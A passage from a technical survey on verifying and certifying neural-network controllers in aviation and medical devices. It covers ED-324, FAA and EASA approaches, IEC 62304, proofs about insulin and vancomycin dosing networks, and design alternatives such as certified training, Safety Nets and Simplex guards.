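The first issue of *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025) covers only supervised learning for networks that don't change in service, up to level C. Applicants can't use it if the safety assessment assigns level A or B. EASA has set the same initial limit on level. Losing control of an aircraft can be catastrophic, so these limits exclude a network with full authority over the flight controls.

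In 2023, Cofer proposed a less restrictive approach that would allow a network at any level, including A, if it has a few well-defined numerical inputs and the applicant can justify the claim that it has no unintended behaviour. The justification could come from formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. Most small neural controllers have such inputs, but the joint committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

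Publication has also been delayed. A first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 and gives the group's next meeting as 7 December.

### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is common in control because it needs no examples of correct commands, but that also makes it a poor fit for rules built around data sets. The first issue of ED-324 leaves it out. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of what the standard would need to add, with a target date of 30 June 2027. SAE International and EUROCAE expect a second issue to cover reinforcement learning.

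The exclusion depends on how a network was trained. But after training, the network is a fixed formula, and a proof about its output holds however its weights were set. If the controllers of Holt and his colleagues flew aircraft, those trained to imitate examples would fall within the supervised category and those trained by trial and error would not, although a verifier could analyse both in the same way.

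A developer could train a second network by supervised learning to copy the commands of the first. The copy might satisfy the wording of the standard, but the answers it was trained to treat as correct would come from a controller that nobody had assured. An authority would probably still ask how that controller had learned and whether the training examples included its mistakes. A network that imitates model predictive control, as the pendulum controller of Hose and colleagues does, avoids this problem because engineers can review the planning method directly.

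### The American route

The FAA is learning from individual applications before it writes general rules. When existing methods don't fit, the applicant and the FAA agree on a means of compliance and record it in an issue paper. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with less critical functions and with networks that no longer learn once installed. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* states that traditional design assurance is not enough for machine learning systems.

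Collins provided the best-documented case, a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The network only advises the pilot, so it was classified as level D. Collins supplied a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the data and training, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such a network can comply. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins said the company worked with the FAA for over a year and the aim was to test the certification process.

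The case shows that developers can follow the existing process for a neural network at a low level of criticality. It doesn't show that a formal proof can receive certification credit, because the evidence Bezzecchi and colleagues describe consists of documents, data and tests.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements based on them and show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

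| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its intended operating conditions |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error in use |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes |
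| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all the valid inputs |

Several of these suit a smooth controller. A limit on the network's slope also limits its sensitivity. A final output of $30\tanh(z)$ limits the command even outside the intended operating conditions, provided $z$ is a valid number. Precision is harder to show for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, because its training provides no expected outputs to compare its commands with.

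### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are also considering three Overarching Properties as an alternative for software that DO-178C's list of objectives doesn't suit. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what people want. Correctness means that the product behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything else in the product causes no unacceptable harm. Applicants build a structured argument for each property and support its premises with evidence.

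*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway after touchdown. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a conventional flight management system and autopilot steer it. The researchers had already tested their arguments on a level D example, and they assumed level A here to make the test more demanding.

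A proof about a network could support correctness but not intent, because it can't show that engineers chose the right requirement. Paul and colleagues also argue that analysing a model in isolation isn't enough, since hazards arise from its interaction with the rest of the aircraft. Their work covers only supervised learning. The US Department of Transportation sponsored it, but it doesn't represent FAA policy, and no aircraft has gained approval through it.

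### Bounding the error over every input

Evidence of generalisation is usually statistical. If 1,000 random tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below 0.46% with 99% confidence, provided the tests represent real operation. The network with two tanh neurons exceeds its limit on about 0.2% of its inputs, so it could pass such a test. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about 4.6 million tests with no failures.

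Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, describes how Collins replaces this estimate with a proof. Let $g(x)$ be the correct answer and $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable error. The aim is to prove that

$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x\in X.$$

The method divides the input space into regions and uses a verifier to try to prove the error limit in each one. Where the proof fails, engineers add data and divide the region further.

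An invented example shows how the extra data can help. Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's fuel flow from its weight. The correct values are 2.40 tonnes per hour at 60 tonnes and 2.46 at 62 tonnes, and the correct value never falls as weight rises. The verifier proves that the network's output stays between 2.39 and 2.48 for all weights in this range. In the worst case, the network gives 2.48 where the correct value is 2.40, so the error is at most 0.08. If the limit is 0.05, these bounds are too wide to prove that the network meets it.

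The engineers then calculate the correct value at 61 tonnes, which is 2.43, and split the region there:

| Weight, tonnes | Correct value | Network output | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 61 | 2.40 to 2.43 | 2.39 to 2.44 | 0.04 |
| 61 to 62 | 2.43 to 2.46 | 2.43 to 2.47 | 0.04 |

Both halves now meet the limit. The split narrows the range of correct values as well as the bounds on the network.

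This reasoning requires some knowledge of how the correct function behaves between data points. In this example, fuel flow never falls as weight rises, but a limit on the function's slope could also work. Without such a fact, the function could take any value between two data points, and no finite data set could support the proof. The method therefore suits a network that replaces a known algorithm, because engineers can use the algorithm to calculate more correct answers and can study how it behaves. A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually has no such algorithm to compare against.

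The number of regions also grows with the number of inputs, as quickly as the number of points in a test grid does. Collins reduces the work by refining only the regions that fail, but Clavière still recommends the method only for networks with few inputs and clear limits on each input. Collins verified one avionics function this way.

An error bound over the whole input space could also help meet DO-333's completeness requirement, because it specifies the output to within $\varepsilon$ for every input, including those between test points. A list of separate safety properties seldom does this.

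### Matching proofs to objectives

NASA researchers have matched their own verification tools to EASA's objectives and noted that some of the results apply only to ReLU networks. The table below matches the kinds of proof described so far to those objectives. Matches marked "Inferred" follow from the wording of the objective but do not appear in any of the named sources.

| What the proof shows | Objective it could support | Basis |
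|---|---|---|
| Small input changes have a limited effect | EASA: stability and robustness | EASA |
| Small input changes have a limited effect | FAA: sensitivity | Inferred |
| The output moves in the right direction | EASA: intended behaviour | EASA, Cofer |
| The error is limited for every input | Generalisation | Clavière |
| The error is limited for every input | EASA: LM-04 | Inferred |
| The error is limited for every input | FAA: precision | Inferred |
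| The error is limited for every input | DO-333: complete requirements | Inferred |
| The command stays within its limits | DO-178C: compliance with a requirement | Inferred |
| Rounding or a substitute activation function has a limited effect | EASA: LM-06 | Inferred |
| The closed loop stays safe | System safety assessment; Overarching Properties: correctness | Inferred |

Most of the matches are inferred, so an applicant would need the authority's agreement before relying on them. The table leaves out data quality because a proof about the finished network can't show that its training data were accurate or representative.

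### Process evidence or a finished model?

The FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. The Boeing collision-avoidance network illustrates the concern, because Marabou found unintended behaviour in it after engineers had tested it in flight. Ford likewise argues that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network. The aerospace trade association AIA also wants regulators to focus on the final safety goals.

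People can't read a network's design from its weights, so SAE International & EUROCAE ask for controls on the data and training, with stricter controls where a failure would do more harm. EASA (2026) argues that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. A good test result means little if the test examples leaked into the training data, and only records of the data and training process can rule that out.

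For a small controller with a few numerical inputs, a proof about the finished network should reduce the need for evidence about training, because the proof holds however the weights were produced. But it still depends on the input limits, the reference function and the model of the aircraft, and the evidence for those comes from the development process. The FAA's list includes data completeness, so its approach also covers more than the finished model.

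Formal verification suits large vision networks less well, because engineers can seldom state a requirement for every possible image. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that formal verifiers are too slow, and too limited to small ReLU networks, to handle real aerospace models. It favors black-box methods, including a statistical verifier that concentrates its samples efficiently. The results for GenBaB and SLiR show that formal verifiers are no longer restricted to ReLU, but many vision systems are still too large for them.

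In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov expects formal methods to play a large role in approving machine learning on aircraft. Kirov, Clavière and Cofer all work for Collins, which also co-wrote ForMuLA and developed the cruising-altitude network. Much of the published case for formal methods in this field therefore comes from one company, and similar results from other manufacturers would strengthen it. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that applicants may have to duplicate their certification work for Europe and the United States until the authorities agree on a common approach.

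## What evidence do the rules for medical software ask for?

Automated insulin delivery shows how the medical rules apply to a neural controller. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can kill within hours, and the device can't take back a dose, as Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) explain in *GlucOS*. Two international standards shape most of the evidence about such software. IEC 62304 covers how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software, and ISO 14971 covers risk management for the whole device.

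### Safety classes under IEC 62304

The manufacturer classifies the software by the harm it could cause, after allowing for any protection outside the software. Class A software poses no unacceptable risk. Class B software could cause a non-serious injury, and class C software could cause a serious injury or death. An insulin controller would normally belong to class C.

| Activity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
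| Plan the work, write requirements and test the complete software against them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control versions and changes, and resolve reported problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Document the architecture and test how the parts work together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verify each software unit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Document and verify a detailed design for each unit | No | No | Yes |

The detailed design of a class C network is the natural place to record the exact activation function, including the coefficients of any learned curve and how the curve behaves outside the grid. Unlike DO-178C, IEC 62304 sets no structural coverage targets, so manufacturers must decide how much testing is enough.

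A proof about the network can't lower its safety class, because manufacturers must assign the class on the assumption that the software will fail. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, says manufacturers often misread this rule. Protection outside the software can lower the class, for example if a pump physically can't deliver more than a certain amount per hour.

IEC (2006) does not cover validation or final release of the device, even if the device consists entirely of software, so evidence that the treatment works for patients has to come from elsewhere.

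### Where a proof fits in risk management

ISO 14971 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Manufacturers trace the events that could lead to harm, such as a network predicting that glucose will rise when it is about to fall, the controller increasing the insulin dose, and the patient having a seizure. They then reduce the risk, preferably through a safer design, otherwise through protective measures, and only as a last resort through warnings. They verify that each measure is in place and works, and they keep collecting evidence after the device goes on sale.

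Neither standard requires a formal proof, but both let the manufacturer choose the verification method, so a proof can be used as evidence that a risk control works. A proved limit on the dose could serve this purpose, but it would not protect against a sensor that reads too high.

In the United States, a proof can also serve as evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its support. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests submitting one for infusion pumps. They wrote an assurance case for an insulin system that uses a neural network and marked every point where the argument depends on whether the device serves one patient or a population.

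### The revision of IEC 62304

The current edition dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. The second edition is still a draft. In July 2026, the Johner Institute reported that the committee had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and planned to circulate another. Publication might not come until 2029.

The draft replaces the three classes with two levels. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), Level I corresponds roughly to class A, and Level II to classes B and C. The draft scope on BSI's *BS EN IEC 62304 BS EN 62304 Ed2. Medical device software* page includes AI software but excludes data quality, the validation of emergent AI behaviour, and the validation of software tools used to design devices. IEC 62304 therefore has no equivalent of aviation's tool qualification levels, and a manufacturer would need another basis for trusting a neural network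 verifier.

IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that the July working draft puts its AI guidance in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements. If the final version keeps this arrangement, the revision will not require proofs for neural networks.

### What researchers have proved about glucose networks

Researchers verified insulin controllers before neural networks became common in them. *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) analysed a simple controller that switches between preset insulin rates. In neural designs, the network usually predicts future glucose, and a conventional algorithm uses the prediction to choose the dose.

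Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, checked glucose predictors for the basic property that more insulin must never raise the predicted glucose if nothing else changes. They trained three small ReLU networks on clinical trial data. Each network uses the past 30 minutes of glucose and insulin data to predict glucose an hour ahead.

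The check used two copies of the network with the same inputs, except that one copy received up to 0.1 units more insulin at a single time. Mixed-integer programming then found the largest amount by which the extra insulin could raise the prediction. If that amount is zero or less for every insulin input, the property holds.

| Network | Root-mean-square error, mg/dL | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary hidden layers | 46 | Violated |
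| Glucose and insulin kept apart in the first layer | 47 | Violated |
| The same, with restricted weights | 46 | Proved |

In one violation, a trial participant's glucose readings had fallen to a dangerously low 43 mg/dL. Changing the insulin dose 15 minutes earlier from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the network's glucose prediction from 181.4 to 207.7 mg/dL. A controller that relied on this prediction might give insulin to someone who urgently needs sugar. Kushner and her co-authors suggest this happens because people take large doses just before meals, so the data often show glucose rising after insulin, and the network has no meal input to explain the rise.

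The third network satisfies the property by design, much as monotone KANs do. Along every path from an insulin input to the output, the product of the weights is zero or negative, and ReLU is a function that never decreases. The same argument would work for tanh or softplus, but not for SiLU or GELU.

This proof covers only the direction of the effect, so a network that ignored insulin would also pass. The network that did pass still had a root-mean-square error of 46 mg/dL, which is large when the normal range starts at 70 and a reading of 43 is an emergency.

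Bagheri and her colleagues tested a wider set of properties. Their network, with layers of 8, 8 and 6 neurons, predicts glucose over the next half hour from an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data. Its error was far lower, at 3.03 mg/dL, but its data came from a simulator. When they first set ranges from the data and thresholds from the medical literature, every property they checked with the verifier failed.

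The researchers then adjusted the ranges and thresholds until some properties held. With glucose readings of exactly 180 mg/dL, the network always predicted more than 200 after a certain meal. The property failed when they allowed readings from 180 to 183. Glucose sensors are often wrong by more than 3 mg/dL, so the successful proof would be of little use in a real device. Choosing thresholds by trial and error also weakens the evidence, because a safety requirement should come from what patients need.

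Explanation methods can supplement this work but can't replace it. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. These values can show that a network has learned a wrong relationship in the cases examined, but they can't rule one out in other cases.

### A proof that covers repeated doses

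The glucose proofs concern single predictions. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves a property of a complete feedback loop for dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration gets too high. The controller has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons and chooses a dose every 12 hours.

In their model, a dose $D$ raises the concentration to a peak and then wears off. The height of the peak is $DP$, where $P$ depends on the patient:

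$$P=\frac{k_a}{V(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_et^*}-e^{-k_at^*}\right), \qquad t^*=\frac{\ln(k_a/k_e)}{k_a-k_e}.$$

Here $k_a$ and $k_e$ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, $V$ is the volume in which the drug spreads, and $t^*$ is the time of the peak. If the current concentration is $c$ and the limit is $C$, the network must always choose a dose with

$$c+DP\le C.$$

Once the patient's values are known, $P$ is a number, so this condition is linear and Marabou can check it. The rest of the proof uses the proof assistant Rocq. If the time between doses is at least $t^*$, every earlier dose is wearing off when the next one is given. The total therefore never exceeds $c+DP$ before the following dose. The same argument applies at each step, so the result covers any number of doses, which ordinary reachability analysis can't do.

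Several limits remain:

- **The drug's route.** The model assumes that patients swallow vancomycin. The gut absorbs very little of it, so doctors treat severe infections in the body by infusing it into a vein.
- **The starting concentration.** The total in the theorem leaves out any drug already in the blood before the first dose. The same argument should cover it, but the theorem as stated does not.
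- **The link between the tools.** Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an assumption, without a certificate to check.
- **The benefit to the patient.** Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats infections, and a controller that gave almost no drug would satisfy the property.

### What patient variability leaves unproved

The Rocq proof covers every patient that the equations can describe, but Marabou checks one set of patient values at a time. If those values are wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too. Suppose $k_a=1$ and $k_e=0.1$ per hour, $V=50$ litres, the limit is 20 mg/L and the current concentration is 10 mg/L. The condition then allows a dose of about 645 mg. If the patient's volume is really 40 litres, the same dose adds up to 12.5 mg/L instead of 10, so $c+DP$ is 22.5 mg/L and the condition fails. The actual peak is about 20.4 mg/L, which is still above the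 limit. It is lower than 22.5 because the body clears some of the earlier drug before the new dose peaks.

A manufacturer could prove the property for a range of volumes, but the permitted doses would be smaller. For insulin, the proof would still not cover any effects that the equations omit, such as those of illness. Kushner and her colleagues use no patient equations, so their proof can't show that a patient's glucose stays in a safe range.

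Sampling can cover more sources of variation. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a check of an insulin pump model on 1,000 simulated days in which seven quantities vary, including insulin sensitivity, body weight and sensor noise. The check took 4.3 minutes. The result is statistical evidence, not a proof, and it depends on choosing realistic distributions for the seven quantities.

All of these proofs concern research networks, not authorised devices. According to Bagheri and colleagues, one commercial insulin system, Tandem's Control-IQ, predicts glucose with simple linear regression. Venugopalan and colleagues reported in 2024 that no automated insulin delivery system used deep neural networks, so none could have relied on a proof about such a network. A manufacturer may have used such a proof since then without publishing it.

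### Why retraining can void a proof

Patients change, so a predictor that works today may need retraining. *Staying Alive* (2025) simulates a person with type 2 diabetes whose insulin sensitivity falls by 40% over a year. After retraining, the old proof applies only to a network that the device no longer runs, and the properties it established may not hold for the new one. Bagheri and her colleagues trained a small network and a larger one for the same task, and each satisfied some properties that the other violated.

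Learned activation functions make the problem worse because the verifier has to derive new bounds for each learned curve. With tanh, retraining changes the weights and the intervals that reach each neuron, but the rules for enclosing the function still apply.

For example, suppose one curve in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network gives the predicted effect of an insulin dose between 0 and 5 units. The curve is a single-piece cubic spline with coefficients 0, −10, −30 and −60 mg/dL. Each coefficient is lower than the one before, which proves that the curve never rises. After retraining, the coefficients are 0, −30, 0 and −20, and the predicted effect rises from −14.2 to −12.5 mg/dL as the dose increases from 1.9 to 3.5 units. More insulin raises the prediction, which is the fault that Kushner and her colleagues found.

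The manufacturer may be able to reuse some of the earlier work. If it proves that each new curve stays close to the old one, the sensitivity formula of Schwartz and colleagues bounds the change in the output. A dose limit with enough margin would then still hold. Monotonicity might be lost, because a tiny change in a curve's values can reverse its slope. For a network that is monotone by design, checking the signs of the weights or the order of the coefficients is enough to confirm monotonicity.

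Venugopalan and colleagues avoid the problem by putting the limit outside the network. Their verified code compares the network's dose with that of a simple controller and lets the network give at most three hours' worth of background insulin more than the controller would. Users can replace the network without affecting the proof. Seven people have used the system. The proof covers the code, but the claim that the body can safely absorb that much extra insulin rests on physiology.

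### Change plans in the United States

In the United States, a manufacturer can seek authorisation for future updates through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes that follow it need no new submission. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a final document from August 2025 that replaced a December 2024 version.

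The manufacturer proposes the tests, so a plan could include a proof. It might require these steps after each retraining:

1. Use the properties and input ranges fixed in the original plan, so that nobody can relax them to obtain a pass.
2. Compute new bounds for every learned activation function, including the error between sample points.
3. Run the verifier again, with an allowance for rounding on the device.
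4. Repeat the performance tests, because a safe network may still predict badly.
5. Release the update only if the verifier proves every property. If any result is "unknown", keep the old network.

The plan would also need a time limit. Marabou took 16 days to prove one property of Bagheri and her colleagues' larger network, which would be impractical if the network were updated weekly or if every patient had a separate one.

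The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices is less settled. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft from January 2025 that covers a product's whole life, including its data, risks and user interface. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list of lower-priority topics. Manufacturers can use the draft to understand the agency's thinking, but it isn't binding.

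### Two laws in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, places closed-loop treatment systems, such as automated insulin systems, in class III, its highest risk class. An independent assessor called a notified body must therefore review them before they go on sale. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including verification and validation, but the regulation doesn't require a formal proof. The Johner Institute considers the amended IEC 62304 standard state of the art, although the EU has not formally harmonised that version with the regulation.

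The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, adds further duties. It treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that a notified body must review, which would include a neural insulin controller. The duties cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They don't include formal proof either. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until 2 August 2028, so manufacturers need to check which date applies.

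The AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation both cover retraining. Under the AI Act, a change that the manufacturer planned in the original assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification. But under the Medical Device Regulation, the notified body must approve any change to a class III device that could affect its safety or performance. A manufacturer that retrains an insulin controller would therefore probably need that approval, and a new proof could support the application.

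## Would a different design make the proof easier or unnecessary?

The methods described so far are for proving properties of a finished network. Engineers can also change the design so that they have less to prove. They can choose or train a network that is easier to verify, restrict its inputs to a finite table, guard it with a simpler program, or rely on statistical tests.

### Choosing an activation function that suits the verifier

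*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) compares ReLU, sigmoid and tanh in barrier functions with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. A larger safe region is better because it lets the system operate in more states.

| Task | Activation function | Size of safe region | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test system | ReLU | 2.27 | 15 seconds |
| | Sigmoid | 1.62 | over 3 hours |
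| | Tanh | 2.80 | over 3 hours |
| Avoiding an obstacle | ReLU | 4.99 | 273 seconds |
| | Sigmoid | 2.17 | over 3 hours |
| | Tanh | 3.50 | over 3 hours |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | ReLU | 0.20 | 3.9 hours |
| | Tanh | 0.22 | violation found |

Tanh gave the largest region in two tasks and ReLU in one, so neither was clearly better at the tasks. ReLU networks were much faster to verify, but the researchers verified them with a method designed for ReLU and used the general solvers dReal and Z3 for the others. Part of the gap therefore comes from the tools, since Vertovec and colleagues showed that linear bounds are much faster than dReal on tanh networks. They chose tanh because it consistently gave the largest safe regions.

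ReLU still has the widest choice of complete verifiers, but a ReLU controller's commands change slope abruptly.

Rational functions, like the algebraic substitute for tanh, avoid this problem. *Rational Neural Network Controllers* (2023) replaces tanh with a rational approximation in an existing pendulum controller. The computed region of attraction (the set of starting states from which the pendulum settles at its target) became significantly larger. This may only mean that the new controller is easier to analyse, since the pendulum might settle from just as many states with the tanh controller.

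### Training the network for tight bounds

Two networks can behave identically and still differ in how hard they are to verify. The controllers $-\tanh(x)$ and $2\tanh(x)-3\tanh(x)$ give the same command for every $x$. But for $x$ between −1 and 1, interval bounds put the first command within ±0.762 and the second within ±3.81. Ordinary training does little to discourage large weights that cancel out, but certified training discourages them by including the verifier's bounds in the loss.

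In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train a controller together with a Lyapunov function. Earlier methods searched for individual states that violated the Lyapunov condition and trained on those. Their method, CT-BaB, divides the whole region of interest into boxes, trains to reduce an upper bound on the violation in each box, and splits any box that remains unproved. α,β-CROWN then verifies the finished controller, so a mistake during training can't produce a false proof.

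The table compares CT-BaB with the best earlier method on the same network architectures. α,β-CROWN can start from the whole region or reuse the boxes from training.

| System | Earlier method: time | CT-BaB: time from the whole region | CT-BaB: time with training boxes | Region of attraction, earlier method | Region of attraction, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 |
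| Path tracking, tight steering limit | 34 s | 17.2 s | 3.6 s | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| Quadrotor, full state measured | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 3.29 | 54.4 |
| Quadrotor, state estimated | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 0.0000000067 | 0.0000011 |

CT-BaB gave both larger regions of attraction and shorter verification times, so here making a controller easier to verify did not make it worse. Li and colleagues report a smaller speed-up, a factor of five, for a quadrotor. The comparison measures control performance only by the region of attraction, not by accuracy or energy use.

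Despite the 164-fold improvement in the last row, the new region covers only about 0.1% of the box of states that the researchers considered. The result also depends on reusing the training boxes, which is sound only if together they cover the whole box of states, so a certifier should check that they do. Training with CT-BaB often takes longer than with the earlier method, and Shi and colleagues tested it only on systems with at most eight variables.

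Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) apply the same idea to reachable sets in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*. They trained a ReLU controller to steer a simple vehicle and added a penalty for the volume of the enclosures that CROWN computes. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 4 left the vehicle's behaviour almost unchanged but made the enclosures much tighter. A fast verifier could then work without the extensive splitting that would otherwise be needed.

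They also rewarded enclosures that stop changing. In one run, the enclosure at step 23 lay inside the one at step 22, which proves that the vehicle never leaves the step 22 enclosure. However, that enclosure was about 5.5 units long and the goal was 1 unit long, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal but not that it stops there.

### Restricting the inputs to a table

If a controller has a finite list of possible inputs, engineers can check every one. The advisory tables of the ACAS X collision-avoidance systems nearly meet this condition, but the table for unmanned aircraft needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, and current avionics computers have only a few hundred megabytes.

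Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, study a way to compress such a table without losing any entries. A Safety Net combines a neural network with a second, smaller table that corrects the network's mistakes:

1. Engineers train the network on every entry in the original table. They need no separate test data because the network only has to memorise the table.
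2. They run the network on every entry and compare its advisory with the correct one.
3. They store each input that the network gets wrong, together with the correct advisory, in the smaller table.
4. In flight, the software rounds the measurements to the nearest listed input. It uses the smaller table if the input is there and the network if it isn't.

Together, the network and its table of corrections give the same advisory as the original table for every listed input. A poor network only needs a larger table of corrections, so the activation function affects the memory required but not the guarantee, and nobody has to bound it. Christensen and colleagues argue that the exhaustive check meets EASA's objective LM-04, which concerns limits on the error for new inputs, because no listed input is new. The guarantee doesn't show that the original table avoids collisions.

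They built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems that give horizontal and vertical advisories. HCAS uses 40 networks with 53,792 inputs each, and VCAS uses nine networks with about 4.05 million inputs each. They compared ReLU, leaky ReLU and GELU in networks with two to seven hidden layers of 25 to 200 neurons, and trained every design five times.

ReLU had the lowest median error rate, and GELU's results varied more between runs. Christensen and colleagues suggest that ReLU suits the sharp boundaries between advisories, but they did not test this explanation. They show ReLU's lead in plots and report total sizes only for ReLU systems, so it is unclear how much memory ReLU saved compared with the other two.

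The final HCAS networks have three hidden layers of 100 neurons and get 99.65% of inputs right on average. The VCAS networks have five layers of the same size and get 97.77% right. The last column below is a separate calculation of the memory needed to store only the correct advisory for every input, at one byte each.

| System | Networks | Corrections | Safety Net total | Plain table of advisories |
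|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 2.05 MiB |
| VCAS | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. HCAS, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft. A plain table would give the same advisories as either Safety Net in less memory, so these two systems don't need a neural network. More compact storage could reduce the VCAS Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, but a plain table at half a byte per advisory would take about 17 MiB.

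Compression could matter more at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion inputs for each part of the system, but they have not built a Safety Net of that size.

The check covers only the listed points, while a real aircraft's position varies continuously. HCAS avoids the problem by rounding to the nearest listed point, but its largest listed distances are 8,000 feet apart, so rounding can change the other aircraft's distance by up to 4,000 feet. The original ACAS X software instead interpolates between table entries, so a Safety Net can give different advisories from the original between listed points.

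Rounding inputs to multiples of 0.01 would remove the spike in the two-tanh network from the introduction, because the network would never receive 0.505 and its output would stay close to zero. But the controller's commands would then jump from one grid point to the next, losing the smoothness that engineers wanted from tanh. A closed-loop proof would also have to treat the rounding as a sensor error. Without rounding, checking the grid points doesn't prove anything about the inputs between them.

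The original Safety Net design from 2021 divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used DeepPoly, then slower solvers, to check the network throughout each box. Any box without a proof went into the table of corrections. This extends the guarantee to continuous inputs, but it again requires proved bounds on the activation function. It also requires a correct answer for every box, which is usually unavailable for a controller trained by trial and error.

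### Guarding the network while it runs

The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance main controller with a simpler backup. A decision module switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup couldn't recover. Engineers verify the backup and the decision module but don't have to prove anything about the main controller, so it can use any activation function and they can retrain it without repeating the safety proof.

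The unstable plant from the section on closed loops shows what the switch requires. With a command $u$ between −1 and 1, the plant follows

$$x_{k+1}=1.05x_k+0.1u_k.$$

Suppose the backup's command is $-x$, limited to the range from −1 to 1. The backup then reduces every deviation smaller than 2. For example, if the deviation $x$ is between 1 and 2, the next value is $1.05x-0.1$, which is less than $x$.

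The decision module must assume the network could give the worst possible command, which pushes a positive deviation $x$ to $1.05x+0.1$. This stays below 2 only if $x$ is below about 1.81, so the module should switch to the backup above 1.80. If the switch takes effect one update late, the threshold falls to 1.62. A sensor error of up to 0.1 lowers it further, to 1.52. Each allowance reduces the range of deviations over which the network can stay in control.

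The safety argument therefore still requires engineers to prove that:

- the backup keeps the system safe from every state in which it might take over
- the decision module switches early enough, whatever the network commands
- the software handles invalid or missing outputs from the network
- repeated switching between the two controllers can't itself make the system unsafe.

To catch a NaN, the software should accept a command only if it is between −1 and 1, rather than reject it only if it is above or below those limits.

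The drawbacks of Simplex depend on whether a good backup exists. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and stopping an insulin pump doesn't undo an overdose. A guard on the pump, such as the dose limit of Venugopalan and colleagues, therefore has to act before the insulin is delivered. Simplex avoids the difficulty of analysing the network, but the proof about the backup still depends on an uncertain model of the aircraft or patient.

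**Checking a barrier function during operation.** A neural barrier function may be too large to verify in advance. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the function only over the states that the system might soon reach. At every update, the monitor computes a set that contains every state the system could enter within a fixed time, given the limits on its commands. If this set contains an unsafe state, the monitor checks the barrier function's conditions along the nearby boundary of the safe region. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response, such as a switch to a backup controller.

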